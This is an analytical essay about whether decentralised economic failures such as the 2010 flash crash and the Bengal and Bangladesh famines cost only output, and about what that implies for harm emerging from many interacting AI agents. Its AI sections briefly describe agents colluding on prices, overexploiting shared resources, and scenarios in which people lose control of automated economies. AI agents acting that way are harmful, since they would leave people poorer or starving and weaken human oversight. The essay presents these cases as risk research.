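# Market-driven famine, Russia's 1990s mortality crisis and the worst case for failures among AI agents

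## Do economic failures cost only lost output?

Economic failures range from stock-market crashes and bank runs to recessions, depressions and famines in which food stays on sale. Some have an obvious cause, such as a fraud or a blockade. Others result from many separate decisions to buy, sell, hire, lend or hold back, made by people who neither planned nor wanted the outcome. Most failures of this kind leave people poorer for a while, but a few have coincided with mass death. In the Bengal famine of 1943, millions of people in British-ruled India died while markets went on selling rice. In Russia, death rates rose after 1991, during the move away from the Soviet planned economy, and there were millions of additional deaths. Scholars still disagree about how much of the blame in each case belongs to markets rather than governments.

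Both cases bear on the newer question of how much harm a large number of AI agents could do together if no human or machine intended any. AI agents are AI systems that pursue tasks over many steps and act through tools, markets or messages. If decentralised failures can only cost money, the answer is fairly comforting, because the harm would be no worse than roughly that of a bad depression.

### The recoverable-loss view

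According to the recoverable-loss view, the only loss from decentralised economic failures is output, which later growth restores. There are good reasons to hold this view. A crash in share prices doesn't destroy factories or skills, so the economy can produce what it did before once people resume trading. Much of the apparent loss is also a transfer, because when someone panics and sells at half price, the buyer gains what the seller loses. And when people do lose real goods, money provides a common unit for adding up the damage, comparing it with other damage and, in principle, compensating the losers.

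The arithmetic of growth helps too. If output falls by a fraction $L$ and then grows at a rate $g$ each year, it regains its old level after

$$t=\frac{\ln\left(1/(1-L)\right)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. A 5% fall followed by 2% growth takes about two years and seven months to undo. A 15% fall, which is a depression, takes five and a half years at 3% growth. The goods that nobody made in the meantime are gone for good, and economists argue over whether output also climbs back to its old trend line. Still, on this view the loss is finite and mostly temporary, and a richer future can absorb it. Many recessions look roughly like this, with few deaths by the standards of a famine.

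### The flash crash of May 2010

The flash crash illustrates the view well. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices suddenly fell and rebounded. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main share indices were already more than 4% down on the previous day when they dropped a further 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices over 60% away from those of the same securities moments earlier. By the close, the indices were about 3% below the previous day's level. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, put the momentary fall in value at over a trillion dollars.

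The trouble in ordinary shares began at 2:45 and had mostly passed by 3:00, according to FOW's trade-press account, *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Between 2:40 and 3:00, about $56 billion of shares changed hands, more than 98% of them at prices within 10% of their 2:40 level. A few trades went through at a penny or at $100,000. People who sold near the bottom could have lost a lot, FOW notes, but the market lost a trillion dollars in value and regained most of it in under an hour.

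The cause of the recovery matters for the view that economic losses are recoverable. Critch and Russell credit humans, who stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, and they warn that this may not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and pervasive. In the trade-press account, selling pressure eased and buyers came back. In both accounts the recovery depended on particular events, and one quick rebound is weak evidence that such losses are generally recoverable.

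The crash is also a small, clear example of an emergent failure, meaning a large harm that arises from the interaction of many actors, none of whom intends it. Three tests identify such failures.

1. Nobody aimed at the harm.
2. Each act was reasonable to the actor, given what that actor knew and wanted. (It need not have been kind, or even lawful.)
3. The harm came from the interaction of the acts. Take any one of them alone, with everyone else behaving as on an ordinary day, and the harm disappears or shrinks to something minor.

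On 6 May, one large investor wanted to make a routine hedge of shares it already held. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader set an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When panicked traders pass contracts back and forth, volume rises and such an algorithm sells faster. Bart Chilton, then a commissioner of the futures regulator, concluded that there was "no one culprit". In his account, *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), bad economic news from Europe had made markets nervous all day, and buyers were already scarce when the sale, worth over $4 billion, hit them. Arbitrageurs, whose job is to profit from price gaps between markets, then carried the disruption from one trading venue to the next within minutes.

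At least one participant in the crash was allegedly trying to cheat the others. In April 2015 the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation, against the trader Navinder Singh Sarao. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the charges covered "spoofing" algorithms, which place orders that the trader means to cancel, and Sarao had placed thousands of E-mini orders just before the crash. But a spoofer wants to move prices slightly and profit from the difference, not cause a trillion-dollar collapse. The crash therefore probably still passes the test that nobody aimed at the harm, provided "the harm" means the collapse and not the smaller wrongs along the way. Real cases will often need that qualification.

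### Pricing a possible famine

AI risk assessments can also measure harm in money. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research grade scenarios in which people lose the ability to direct or stop AI systems. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 such scenarios, and kept the 12 whose outcomes they could value in money. They wanted to grade each scenario for severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), but they used economic impact as a proxy for both, so each scenario has the same dollar figure on both axes of their graph.

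One of the 12 comes from Critch and Russell, who imagine a "production web" of fully automated companies that trade mostly with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to live. In the best ending, people manage to shut the web down but endure "decades of economic dislocation, deprivation, and possibly famine". Stix and colleagues price that ending at $16.7 trillion. They assume damage on the scale of the Great Depression and apply the roughly 15% fall in world output between 1929 and 1932 to 2025 world output of $111.3 trillion. The calculation does not include deaths. They warn that the figure is likely to be extremely conservative, but the reason they give is that the scenario lasts for decades, while their comparison covers three years.

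The figure is low even as a count of lost output, because it covers only a single year at the bottom of the slump. Ten years at that depth would come to $167 trillion. The omission of deaths is the more interesting gap, though, because other entries in the same table include lives lost.

| Outcome | What the estimate counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Average of two figures: a valuation with each life at $50,000, and all the world's wealth | $543.5 trillion |
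| Pandemic that kills 25–35% of humanity | Lives at $50,000 each | $120 trillion |
| Shutdown of the production web, with possible famine | One year's lost output at the depth of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
| Release of biological weapons that throws the world into chaos | Existing estimates of the economic impact of COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion |

If they had added the famine at $50,000 a death, its three million deaths would have cost $150 billion, less than 1% of the depression's $16.7 trillion. On their graph's logarithmic scale of 0 to 100, the scenario would have moved from 89.70 to 89.73. At $5 million a death, the famine would have cost $15 trillion, nearly as much as the entire depression. The famine's measured severity therefore depends mainly on the dollar value chosen for a life.

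Stix and colleagues do not defend the recoverable-loss view, but they build it into their choice of measure and their notion of persistence. They call economic impact the most tractable proxy, concede that it may be imperfect, and suggest that later work could instead weight each affected person by the damage to their health or wellbeing. They argue that disasters which hurt more people, and hurt them worse, tend to cost more, and for power cuts, hurricanes and wars in general that seems right. By persistence they mean how hard it is to stop a harm in progress. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, and say explicitly that standing the fallen ones back up is a different matter. Short of extinction, then, neither axis separates losses that people can repair from those they can't.

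Similar choices appear in other work on AI risk. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define risk by the probability of an event and the "usually financial" extent of its impact. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, consider deaths but define catastrophic risks as those that "allow for eventual recovery". Their examples include the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Humanity recovered, and a definition based on the survival of civilisation gives no particular reason to consider separately the people who died. None of these writers argues that lost output is the only harm from economic failures.

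### Counting deaths

The usual way to count the dead in a famine or a social collapse is by excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected had an earlier death rate or trend continued. That earlier rate or trend is the baseline. If $D_t$ people die in year $t$ and the baseline predicts $B_t$, the total over the period is

$$E=\sum_t (D_t-B_t).$$

In a hypothetical province of ten million people where 20 in every thousand normally die each year, 200,000 deaths are expected. If 300,000 die, there are 100,000 excess deaths. Counting excess deaths is especially useful where records are poor or doctors write "fever" on every death certificate, because nobody has to decide who starved and who died of malaria while weakened by hunger.

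Counting excess deaths also has weaknesses. If the death rate had been falling and would have reached 19 per thousand that year, the expected figure drops to 190,000 and the excess rises to 110,000, even though the number of actual deaths is the same. A crisis may also kill frail people who would have died within a year or two anyway. Deaths then fall below the baseline afterwards, so a count over a longer period gives a smaller excess. The calculation also doesn't show whether the market, the harvest, the state or an epidemic caused the extra deaths.

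Deaths don't fit the recoverable-loss view, even though analysts can put a price on them. Someone who lost savings in the flash crash could, in principle, have been repaid with interest and ended up no worse off, but a person who has died can't be compensated, and any later growth goes to other people. A price on life is useful only beforehand, when a government has to decide how much to spend on a flood barrier that will save some unknown resident.

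Output is also a poor measure of deaths among poor people. Imagine an economy of 100 people who produce 100 units between them, and suppose that five of the poorest, who produce a fifth of a unit each, starve. If everyone else carries on as before, total output falls by 1%, but output per head rises by about 4%. An analyst who had only the national accounts would see a mild dip in output and a quick improvement in living standards. Real famines disrupt far more than this, so the example is a limiting case, but it shows how economic damage can fail to reflect human damage when the victims had little to sell and little to spend. The two are more closely linked when a hurricane hits a rich coast.

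### Why the question arises for AI agents

Businesses already use groups of AI agents for jobs such as trading assets, and agents that work for different owners will increasingly interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three failure modes, classified by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. Both copies had the goal of letting an ambulance through, but one pulled right and the other left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

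Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" to mean any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which at least one could have done better without making another worse off. Overfishing is a standard example. In GovSim, a test they describe, 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rate is out of date, but the incentive to take a little more than one's share doesn't depend on how capable the agent is. Hammond and colleagues expect greater general ability to fix much miscoordination but think it may make conflict worse.

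Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, above all in markets. One of their historical cases concerns pricing algorithms at German petrol stations.

These modes only partly overlap with emergent failure. The blocked ambulance and the emptied fishery pass all three tests, apart from their size. Hammond and colleagues class extortion as conflict, but it isn't emergent failure because the extorter intends harm. Collusion is a borderline case because sellers who learn to keep prices high want the buyer's money, and any hunger that follows is a side effect.

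The flash crash fits none of the failure modes, because nobody on 6 May had to misread a shared goal, fight or collude for prices to collapse. Hammond and colleagues list it under two of their seven "risk factors": network effects, where a small change spreads through connected agents, and destabilising dynamics, where systems that adapt to one another set off feedback loops. AI agents that manage food, wages or credit could fail in the same way, and those losses might not be reversed as quickly.

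## How can people starve where food is for sale?

In Bengal in 1943, people died in front of well-stocked food shops while the state guarded the stock. The shopkeepers broke no law by keeping their rice, because the people outside had no legal claim to it. *Poverty and Famines*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1981), gives a general theory of famine that covers such cases. Sen defines starvation as some people not having enough food to eat, and distinguishes this from a shortage of food. A shortage can cause starvation, but so can losing a job, wages that lag behind prices, or other people suddenly being able to pay more for food.

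Sen argued against the theory of food availability decline, which attributes a famine to a fall in the food supply per person. In a companion article, *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* (1981), he argued that famines often happen when food is moderately or even plentifully available, and he applied the argument to Bengal in 1943, the Ethiopian province of Wollo in 1973 and Bangladesh in 1974. Scholars still dispute how much food Bengal had, but his own theory doesn't depend on the answer.

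### Endowments and the starvation set

Sen begins with ownership. Suppose I own a loaf of bread because I bought it with money from selling an umbrella, which I made from bamboo grown on land my father left me. Each claim to ownership is legitimate because of an earlier one. In these terms, people starve when they have no such chain that ends in enough food.

A person's endowment is what they own at the start, including their ability to work. The exchange entitlement mapping is the rule that links each possible endowment to every bundle of goods the person could legally turn it into. It depends on whether they can find work and at what wage, what their belongings would sell for, what they can grow or make, and which taxes and benefits apply to them. Osmani (1993), in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, groups these factors into production, exchange and transfers such as unemployment pay.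 The person's entitlement is the set of bundles available from their actual endowment. It excludes loot, which is illegal, and charity, which is legal but which nobody has a right to receive.

In symbols, let $x$ be person $i$'s endowment, $E_i(x)$ the entitlement that results from it, and $F_i$ the set of all bundles with enough food for that person to live on. The starvation set is

$$S_i=\{x : E_i(x)\cap F_i=\varnothing\}.$$

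The set $S_i$ contains every endowment that can't provide an adequate bundle, even through exchange. A person whose endowment lies in $S_i$ suffers an entitlement failure and will starve unless they receive charity or steal. Someone who is hungry but could eat by selling a bicycle hasn't suffered an entitlement failure, at least when we consider only the present.

With just two goods the starvation set is easy to describe. Take a person who needs $A$ units of food and owns $f$ units of food and $g$ units of something else, with prices $p_f$ and $p_g$. That person starves if

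$$f+\frac{p_g}{p_f}\,g<A.$$

A person can enter the set by losing some of $f$ or $g$, as when a family sells its land or its cattle die. A person can also enter it because $p_f$ rises relative to $p_g$, even if their possessions stay the same. Only someone who already holds enough food, with $f\ge A$, is safe from every change in prices, and most people do not hold that much.

Osmani gives the example of a fisherman who lives on rice. He can starve if he loses his boat, catches too little, or catches as much as ever but finds that fish now buys very little rice. People who depend on the state can also starve if a benefit stops or shrinks. Sen thinks rich countries escape famine because of social security, not because they are rich on average, since a long-term unemployed worker in Britain or America has little else to exchange for food.

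### How much food an occupation buys

For studying actual famines Sen uses a much simpler formula. Suppose that each member of occupation $j$ has one thing to sell, in quantity $q_j$ and at price $p_j$. The most food that person can obtain is

$$F_j=\frac{q_j\,p_j}{p_f}.$$

For a labourer, $q_j$ is days of work and $p_j$ is the daily wage. For a barber, $q_j$ is the number of haircuts and $p_j$ is the price of a haircut. For a farmer who grows rice and eats it, $p_j$ and $p_f$ are the same price and cancel out, so the farmer's food is the crop.

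A direct entitlement failure happens when people who grow their own food grow too little of it. A trade entitlement failure happens when people who buy food can no longer afford enough, either because what they sell has fallen in price relative to food or because they can't sell as much of it, like an unemployed labourer or a basket-maker whose customers have stopped buying. Some people, such as Ethiopian herders, can face both kinds of failure, because they eat some of their animals' produce but also sell animals for grain, which gives them more calories than they give up. Sen warns that the formula is a drastic simplification and would be very misleading for an industrial economy, where people hold many kinds of assets and firms buy materials from one another.

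People's access to food depends heavily on how they are paid. A landless labourer and a landless sharecropper both own only their capacity to work, and may be equally poor. The labourer earns a money wage, while the sharecropper keeps part of the harvest. In ordinary years the wage looks safer, because the sharecropper bears the risk of a bad crop. But when the price of food jumps, the sharecropper still has rice to eat, while the labourer's wage buys less of it. If a storm reduces the harvest, a landowner may dismiss some labourers altogether, whereas sharecroppers would each tend to lose some work and income.

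### Starvation with an unchanged supply

An invented example shows how a trade entitlement failure can happen without a fall in the food supply. Ten farm labourers and ten war workers each earn 10 and spend it all on rice. There are 200 units of rice and total spending is 200, so the price is 1 and everyone gets 10 units. The war workers' pay then rises to 30. Total spending rises to 400 and the price doubles to 2, so each war worker gets 15 units and each labourer gets 5. If a person needs 8 units to live, the labourers starve, although there is still enough rice for everyone to have 10 units.

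The subsistence wage, meaning the lowest wage that buys what a worker needs to stay alive, was 8 at the old price and is 16 at the new one. The labourers' pay of 10 has not changed. Nor does the pay rise have to be so large. If the war workers earn $W$, each labourer gets

$$\frac{10}{(100+10W)/200}=\frac{200}{10+W}$$

units, which drops below 8 as soon as $W$ exceeds 15. A rise of more than half is therefore enough.

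Whether this is an emergent failure depends on who raised the pay. If ten employers each raised one worker's wage for their own reasons, the case passes all three tests. A single raise from 10 to 30 would have lifted the price only to 1.10 and left each labourer with about 9 units, so the harm comes from the ten decisions together. If one government set all ten wages, a single decision caused the harm and the case fails the third test, even though the government didn't intend it and the labourers are just as hungry.

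The example exaggerates in one respect, because people whose pay triples don't usually eat three times as much rice. If the war workers spent only half of their new pay on rice, the price would be 1.25 and each labourer would get 8 units, which is just enough. The effect is likely to be stronger when the extra money goes to people who had been underfed, and Sen notes that much of the wartime expansion in Bengal drew in workers from badly paid jobs or unemployment.

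Sen also built a model of Bengal with five classes. Urban workers are guaranteed a food ration at any price, through wages or subsidies. When the ration rises, urban demand pushes up the price for everyone else. Landowners gain because they pay their labourers fixed money wages and now have to sell less rice to cover them. Peasants who live on their own crop are unaffected. Rural labourers lose because their wages buy less food. Rural craftspeople neither work for the landowners nor compete with urban workers for jobs, but they also lose, because some of their customers are labourers, whose spending has not kept up with the price of food.

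Thomas Malthus noticed a related mechanism in 1800, during a food shortage in England. Parishes were topping up the incomes of the poor to help them buy bread. The extra money raised the price of corn, so the poor needed more help, which raised the price again. Malthus nevertheless thought the relief had saved many lives, and Sen's version of the argument shows why. If rich people spend only part of each pound on corn and poor people spend all of it, moving money from rich to poor raises the price of corn by a smaller percentage than it raises the incomes of the poor.

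### Wages and rice in Bolpur

Wage records for the famine are scarce. Sen found some in the log books of a farm and a dairy at Sriniketan, near Bolpur in western Bengal, and compared the daily pay of unskilled men there with local retail prices of rice. In the figures below, December 1941 equals 100.

| Month | Price of rice | Daily wage | Rice that a day's wage bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
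| September 1942 | 114 | 100 | 88 |
| November 1942 | 221 | 84 | 38 |
| February 1943 | 179 | 135 | 75 |
| May 1943 | 557 | 135 | 24 |
| August 1943 | 536 | 168 | 31 |
| December 1943 | 236 | 186 | 79 |

In May 1943 a day's wage bought about 600 grams of rice, 24% of the about 2.5 kilograms it had bought 17 months earlier. That had to feed the labourer and any dependants, and only labourers who found work earned it. Sen has little direct evidence on employment, but if someone worked half as many days as usual, their earnings would have bought only 12% as much rice as before.

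The timing of the price rise made things worse because farm labourers earn much of their income at planting and harvest. The price of rice nearly tripled between January and May 1943, and wages for the winter harvest had been too low to allow for this. By May, the wages labourers had saved to get through the spring bought about a third of the rice they would have bought in January. Sen connects the low wages to a long period of nearly stable prices in Bengal, which had left employers and workers with no habit of adjusting wages to prices.

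Other sellers did no better. By May 1943 a haircut in Bolpur exchanged for 18% as much rice as in December 1941, milk for 21% and fish for 27%. Since the rice price index had risen to 557, the figure for haircuts implies that barbers were charging almost the same money as before. In Calcutta, a much larger market, fish still exchanged for between 41% and 48% of its former amount of rice. These exchange rates understate fishermen's losses, because many also had less fish to sell. From May 1942 the authorities had removed larger boats from much of the river country so that a Japanese invasion force couldn't use them.

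One farm and one dairy are a narrow basis for conclusions about a province of tens of millions of people, but official figures for all of Bengal point the same way. At 1943 prices, a farm wage from the year to March 1943 bought about 32% as much grain as a farm wage had bought in 1939–40. Sen considers that series hard to interpret because it combines wages and prices from different twelve-month periods, but the fall is too large for that mismatch to explain much of it.

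### Who became destitute

If trade entitlement failures caused most of the harm, people who sold labour, fish or services should have suffered more than people who grew rice. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and colleagues collected the best evidence on this in 1944–5. They chose 41 of Bengal's 86 subdivisions, taking into account how severely the famine had affected them, then randomly picked 386 villages within them and surveyed a fifth of the families in each village. They recorded each family's occupation in January 1939, January 1943 and May 1944. Sen used their data to work out how many families in each occupation had become destitute between one date and the next.

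| Occupation at the start of the period | Destitute, January 1939 to January 1943 | Destitute, January 1943 to May 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Transport | 2.4% | 6.0% |
| Agricultural labour | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Craft | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Peasant farming and sharecropping | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The first period lasted four years and the second sixteen months. The yearly rate at which agricultural labourers became destitute rose about eightfold, and the rate for peasants and sharecroppers rose five- to sixfold. The occupations ranked similarly in both periods, so the famine mostly accelerated a process already under way.

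For families falling into destitution, a common last resort was husking rice by hand, which was badly paid, done almost entirely by women and open to anyone. The number of families that lived on husking grew by about two thirds between 1939 and 1944, even though many husking families were falling into destitution. If we count a move into husking as a sign of distress, the distress rates for the famine period become 10.5% for fishing families, 6.1% for agricultural labourers and 1.5% for peasants and sharecroppers.

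These percentages look low for a famine that killed millions, probably in part because the survey took place afterwards and could only reach families with someone left to answer. K. Mukherji's study of five badly hit villages in Faridpur district also recorded families that had disappeared altogether. It found that 40% of agricultural labourers' families had been "wiped off" during 1943, against 6% of peasants and sharecroppers. Five villages can't represent all of Bengal, but the ranking of the groups matches the survey's. When T. Das and his helpers surveyed 820 destitute family units in Calcutta in September 1943, about 41% came from families of agricultural labourers, more than from any other group.

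So the evidence supports Sen on who starved, but it is weaker on why the price of rice rose. A bad enough harvest would also have raised the price and hurt rice buyers before rice growers. In the invented example, if everyone's pay stayed at 10 and the rice supply halved, the labourers would get the same 5 units, but the war workers would starve too.

### Efficient starvation

People can starve in a market that hasn't failed in the economic sense. Economists say that a market has failed when its outcome isn't Pareto efficient, meaning that some change could make at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

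The textbook theory of competitive markets rules out starvation by assuming that everyone could survive without trading. People only accept trades that don't hurt them, so if they can survive without trade, they can survive with it. The assumption is plainly false for a landless labourer, though it may hold for a self-sufficient farmer. Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, drop the assumption and study competitive equilibria in which some people die.

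Such an equilibrium can still be efficient, because the standard proof of efficiency doesn't require anyone to survive. Suppose redistributing the available goods made one person better off and nobody worse off. At the going prices, that person's new bundle must cost more than their income, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their income. The redistributed goods would then cost more in total than all the available goods, which is impossible.

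In the invented example, the proof implies that the outcome in which half the population starves is efficient. Taking 3 units of rice from each war worker would save all ten labourers and leave each war worker with 12 units, 50% more than they need. But this isn't a Pareto improvement, because the war workers would have less than before. With a tax of 6 on each war worker, paid to a labourer, the price would stay at 2, and each war worker would get 12 units and each labourer 8. That outcome is also efficient, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer it to the one in which half the population starves.

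The proof needs several assumptions that real famines break. Buyers and sellers must all be too small to influence prices. There must be a market for everything people care about, and nobody's consumption may affect anyone else except through prices. This last condition rules out contagious disease, as well as war workers who would be happier if someone fed the starving labourers they see.

The proof also requires that everyone, including a dying person, prefers a little more to a little less. If 5 units and 4 units are equally fatal and a labourer doesn't care which he gets, the outcome is no longer efficient, because giving his fifth unit to a war worker would help the worker without making the labourer worse off by his own preferences. Another complication is that there is no market for a survival lottery. The ten labourers have 50 units between them, enough to keep six alive, and they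 might all prefer a 60% chance of survival to certain death.

Repairing every technical failure in a market would not by itself keep people alive, because a person with nothing to sell has no purchasing power even in a perfect market. This does not mean that the markets in Bengal worked well.

### Four limits that Sen acknowledged

Sen listed four weaknesses in his approach. Entitlements can be vague, especially where custom rather than written law governs the use of land. Some food changes hands illegally, which a theory of legal entitlements doesn't cover. People may eat less than they could because of ignorance, fixed food habits or apathy. Finally, the theory deals with starvation, but epidemics cause many famine deaths, and sometimes most of them.

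The second of these is a small problem for Bengal. An official report from March 1943 described looting of rice as frequent, but Sen thinks most recent famines, including Bengal's, happened in societies where the law held and people starved under it. The fourth is more serious. He estimates that deaths directly from starvation peaked in the late summer and autumn of 1943, whereas the overall death rate peaked in December, when cholera, malaria and smallpox were spreading and an excellent harvest was coming in. A theory of how people lose access to food can explain why they became weak, hungry and crowded together, but it can't predict how many of them would then catch cholera.

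### The critics and Osmani's replies

Much of the argument since 1981 has been about what Sen claimed. The economist Peter Bowbrick took him to mean that famines come from a change in who gets the food, not from a shortage, and objected that anyone who believed this would misdiagnose real shortages and fail to import food. Stephen Devereux made a milder version of the point, arguing that in the Ethiopian famine in Wollo, poorer victims suffered from a loss of entitlements and richer ones from a decline in the food supply, so Sen's theory covered only part of the famine.

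Osmani replies that both mistake a framework for a hypothesis. A crop failure causes a direct entitlement failure when it starves a farmer, and a trade entitlement failure when it starves a labourer by raising prices. A decline in food availability is therefore one possible cause of entitlement failure rather than a rival explanation. On this reading, Sen rejected the habit of looking only at the total food supply, which misses famines that have other causes and can't explain why some groups starve while others don't. Osmani admits that Sen's early papers encouraged the confusion, because they defined entitlement more narrowly and left out food that people produce for themselves. Even when a shift in purchasing power causes a famine, importing grain may be the quickest remedy, because relief doesn't have to reverse the cause.

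This defence is convincing, but if entitlement failure is simply the definition of a famine, as Osmani says, then no famine could count against the theory. Saying that entitlement failure caused the deaths in Bengal would also explain very little. A fuller explanation has to show what raised the price of rice, why wages didn't follow, and who could have changed either.

Other critics wanted more history. Utsa Patnaik agreed with Sen that wartime inflation set off the Bengal famine, but she argued that a fall of about 30% in food per head between the world wars had already left the peasants dangerously exposed. Osmani accepts that Sen's case studies are short on history but denies that the framework is to blame, because asking why people had so little to exchange in 1943 already means asking about the decades before. Amrita Rangasami complained that the framework wasn't new. British officials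 in India had been watching wages and prices for signs of famine since the nineteenth century, and one of them, Baird Smith, wrote in the 1860s that "our famines are rather famines of work than food". Osmani grants much of this, but points out that those officials always began with a failed harvest and traced its effects on employment. Sen began with the people who couldn't get food and worked backwards to the cause, so his approach could also account for a famine that started with inflation.

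Alex de Waal's objections, which draw on his research in Sudan, are harder to answer. He found that people in a famine often choose to go hungry rather than sell the animals or tools they need to make a living the following year. Strictly speaking, they have not suffered an entitlement failure, because they could sell these things and buy enough food. Osmani answers by extending the definition over time. If a family can eat adequately this year or next year but not in both, it cannot avoid starvation, so it has suffered an entitlement failure even if it chooses to go hungry this year. That seems right, and Sen had suggested something similar in a footnote, but entitlement failure then depends on what people expect to happen, which makes it much harder to observe.

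De Waal's second objection is that deaths in the famines he studied bore little relation to who had lost access to food. War, mass migration, dirty water and disease mattered more. Osmani accepts these facts and limits the theory to how famines start, not how they develop or whom they kill.

Devereux returned to the subject in a 2001 review of the debate. By then he mainly objected that the approach treats people as isolated individuals, when they belong to households and communities that decide who eats, and treats famines as economic events, when they are just as much political. Osmani's earlier replies do not fully answer the second objection. Sen takes the law as given and analyses what people can obtain within it. In Bengal, the government that enforced the law by posting guards outside food shops could also have handed out the rice.

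## When do separate decisions turn a food shortage into a famine?

Grain merchants do much to make one harvest last until the next. They buy after the harvest, when food is cheap, and sell in the lean months before the next one, when it is expensive. They also move grain from places where it is cheap to places where it is expensive. They do this for profit, but it evens out how much people eat.

The profit can be large because people don't eat much less when food becomes more expensive. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount people buy when the price rises by 1%. Suppose the elasticity for rice is −0.25, and 100 units normally sell at a price of 1. A supply of $q$ units then sells at

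$$p=\left(\frac{100}{q}\right)^{4}.$$

Suppose a harvest of 200 units has to feed a region for two half-years. If people eat 120 units in the first, only 80 remain for the second, and the price rises from 0.48 to 2.44. Anyone who buys early and sells late gets about five times what they paid, so merchants keep buying and storing food until the price gap only just covers their costs. If storage adds 10% to the price, people eat about 101 units in the first half-year and 99 in the second. The same arithmetic applies to two regions with harvests of 120 and 80 and a good road between them.

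Adam Smith made the classic case for leaving grain merchants alone. *Markets and Famines in Pre-Industrial Europe* (Ó Gráda, 2005) summarises his argument that merchants do best by spreading their sales over the year, because those who hold grain too long have to sell at a loss. Smith blamed Europe's food shortages over the previous two centuries on bad harvests, sometimes made worse by war, and blamed clumsy governments for turning shortages into famines.

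### Bangladesh in 1974

Storage only helps if merchants predict the next harvest about right. Suppose 100 units of rice remain for the months before the harvest, and the harvest will bring another 100 for an equally long period afterwards. Floods lead merchants to expect only 80. They sensibly save 10 units, so that people can eat 90 in each period, and the price rises to 1.52. If the harvest is 80, the saving has helped everyone. If it is 100, people have gone short unnecessarily, and the 10 saved units add to a normal crop and lower the price to 0.68.

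Something like this may have happened in Bangladesh in 1974. According to *Famines and Economics* (Ravallion, 1996), rice prices more than doubled between March and October, as newspapers reported flood damage to the crops. Prices then fell almost as sharply in the week or two before the new crop began to arrive in November. That crop was less than 5% smaller than the previous one, which had been unusually large.

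The formula implies that a 5% fall in rice consumption would have raised the price by roughly 23%, which is too little to explain a doubling. General inflation explains part of the remaining increase. *Professor Amartya Sen and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine* (1999) traces the crisis back to 1972, when prices began rising sharply and wages only partly kept up. Rice prices also tend to rise before a harvest in any year.

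Ravallion tested the merchants' judgement more directly. In a survey of wholesale traders and stockholders who had forecast the next day's rice price, he found that every trader tended to overestimate price changes. The survey didn't cover the famine, so for 1974 he used newspaper reports. If merchants use crop news well, a report of flood damage should move today's price only as far as it helps to predict later prices. In 1974 the reports raised prices by more than that, and the merchants' forecasting errors were correlated with public reports of damage. Ravallion concludes that the merchants held back more rice than competitive merchants with sound expectations would have.

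The government could have held prices down by selling grain from its stocks, but merchants had some reason to doubt that it would have enough. The stocks depended partly on foreign aid, and early in 1974 donors had threatened to cut food aid on foreign-policy grounds. Ravallion thinks merchants bet that the government would be unable to respond to a bad harvest, so he puts part of the blame on the government and the donors. Crow, in *US Policies in Bangladesh*, also asks whether American policy helped cause the famine. Bangladesh had similar falls in its food supply before and after 1974, but they did far less damage.

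### Did merchants really store too much?

Bowbrick, the critic of Sen mentioned earlier, thinks speculation almost never causes famine. He imagines a cartel of grain traders trying to starve a country that has enough food. The country needs at least 100 units a year, has 110, and suffers a famine if consumption falls to 80. The cartel has to remove 30 units and buy another 10 to sell at famine prices. It normally handles 6 units, so buying 40 takes roughly ten times its usual money once it has bid the price up by half. If the 30 units then rot, it has to sell the other 10 at four times what it paid to break even, before counting transport, bribes and risk. Each member can also profit by selling early and letting the others hold the stocks.

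Bowbrick argues that a deliberate famine would be ruinously expensive. This is a good argument against a plot, but Ravallion's explanation doesn't involve one. Many people can each hold back a little rice because they all read the same alarming reports, and none of them needs enough money to corner the market. If Bowbrick is right, a famine that involves speculation is more likely to be an emergent failure.

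Bowbrick's objection about prices is harder to dismiss. If merchants had stored far too much, the price should have fallen when they sold the surplus, as it does in the example. He cites figures from Seaman and Holt (1980) that show only a small fall in some parts of Bangladesh and none in others, whereas Ravallion describes a steep fall. The newspaper test doesn't depend on who is right. But there are no reliable figures for merchants' stocks, so without a clear fall in prices it is hard to tell how much rice they held back.

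Bowbrick also argues that merchants were right to store as much as their information suggested, since storing less would have killed more people if the reports had been accurate. Ravallion partly answers this by finding that the merchants overreacted to the news and weren't merely unlucky. Still, one season is little evidence for telling bad judgement from bad luck. If floods like those of 1974 usually ruin the crop, even careful merchants will appear to have overreacted in a year when the crop survives.

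Prices can also rise out of control when nobody misreads the news. In *Speculative Price Bubbles in the Rice Market and the 1974 Bangladesh Famine*, Quddus and Becker (2000) tested weekly rice prices for a bubble, in which people hold rice because they expect to sell it for more later, and that expectation keeps the price rising. Their model assumes that traders forecast rationally. They found some support for a bubble in 1974. If they are right, better crop reports alone might not have stopped the bubble.

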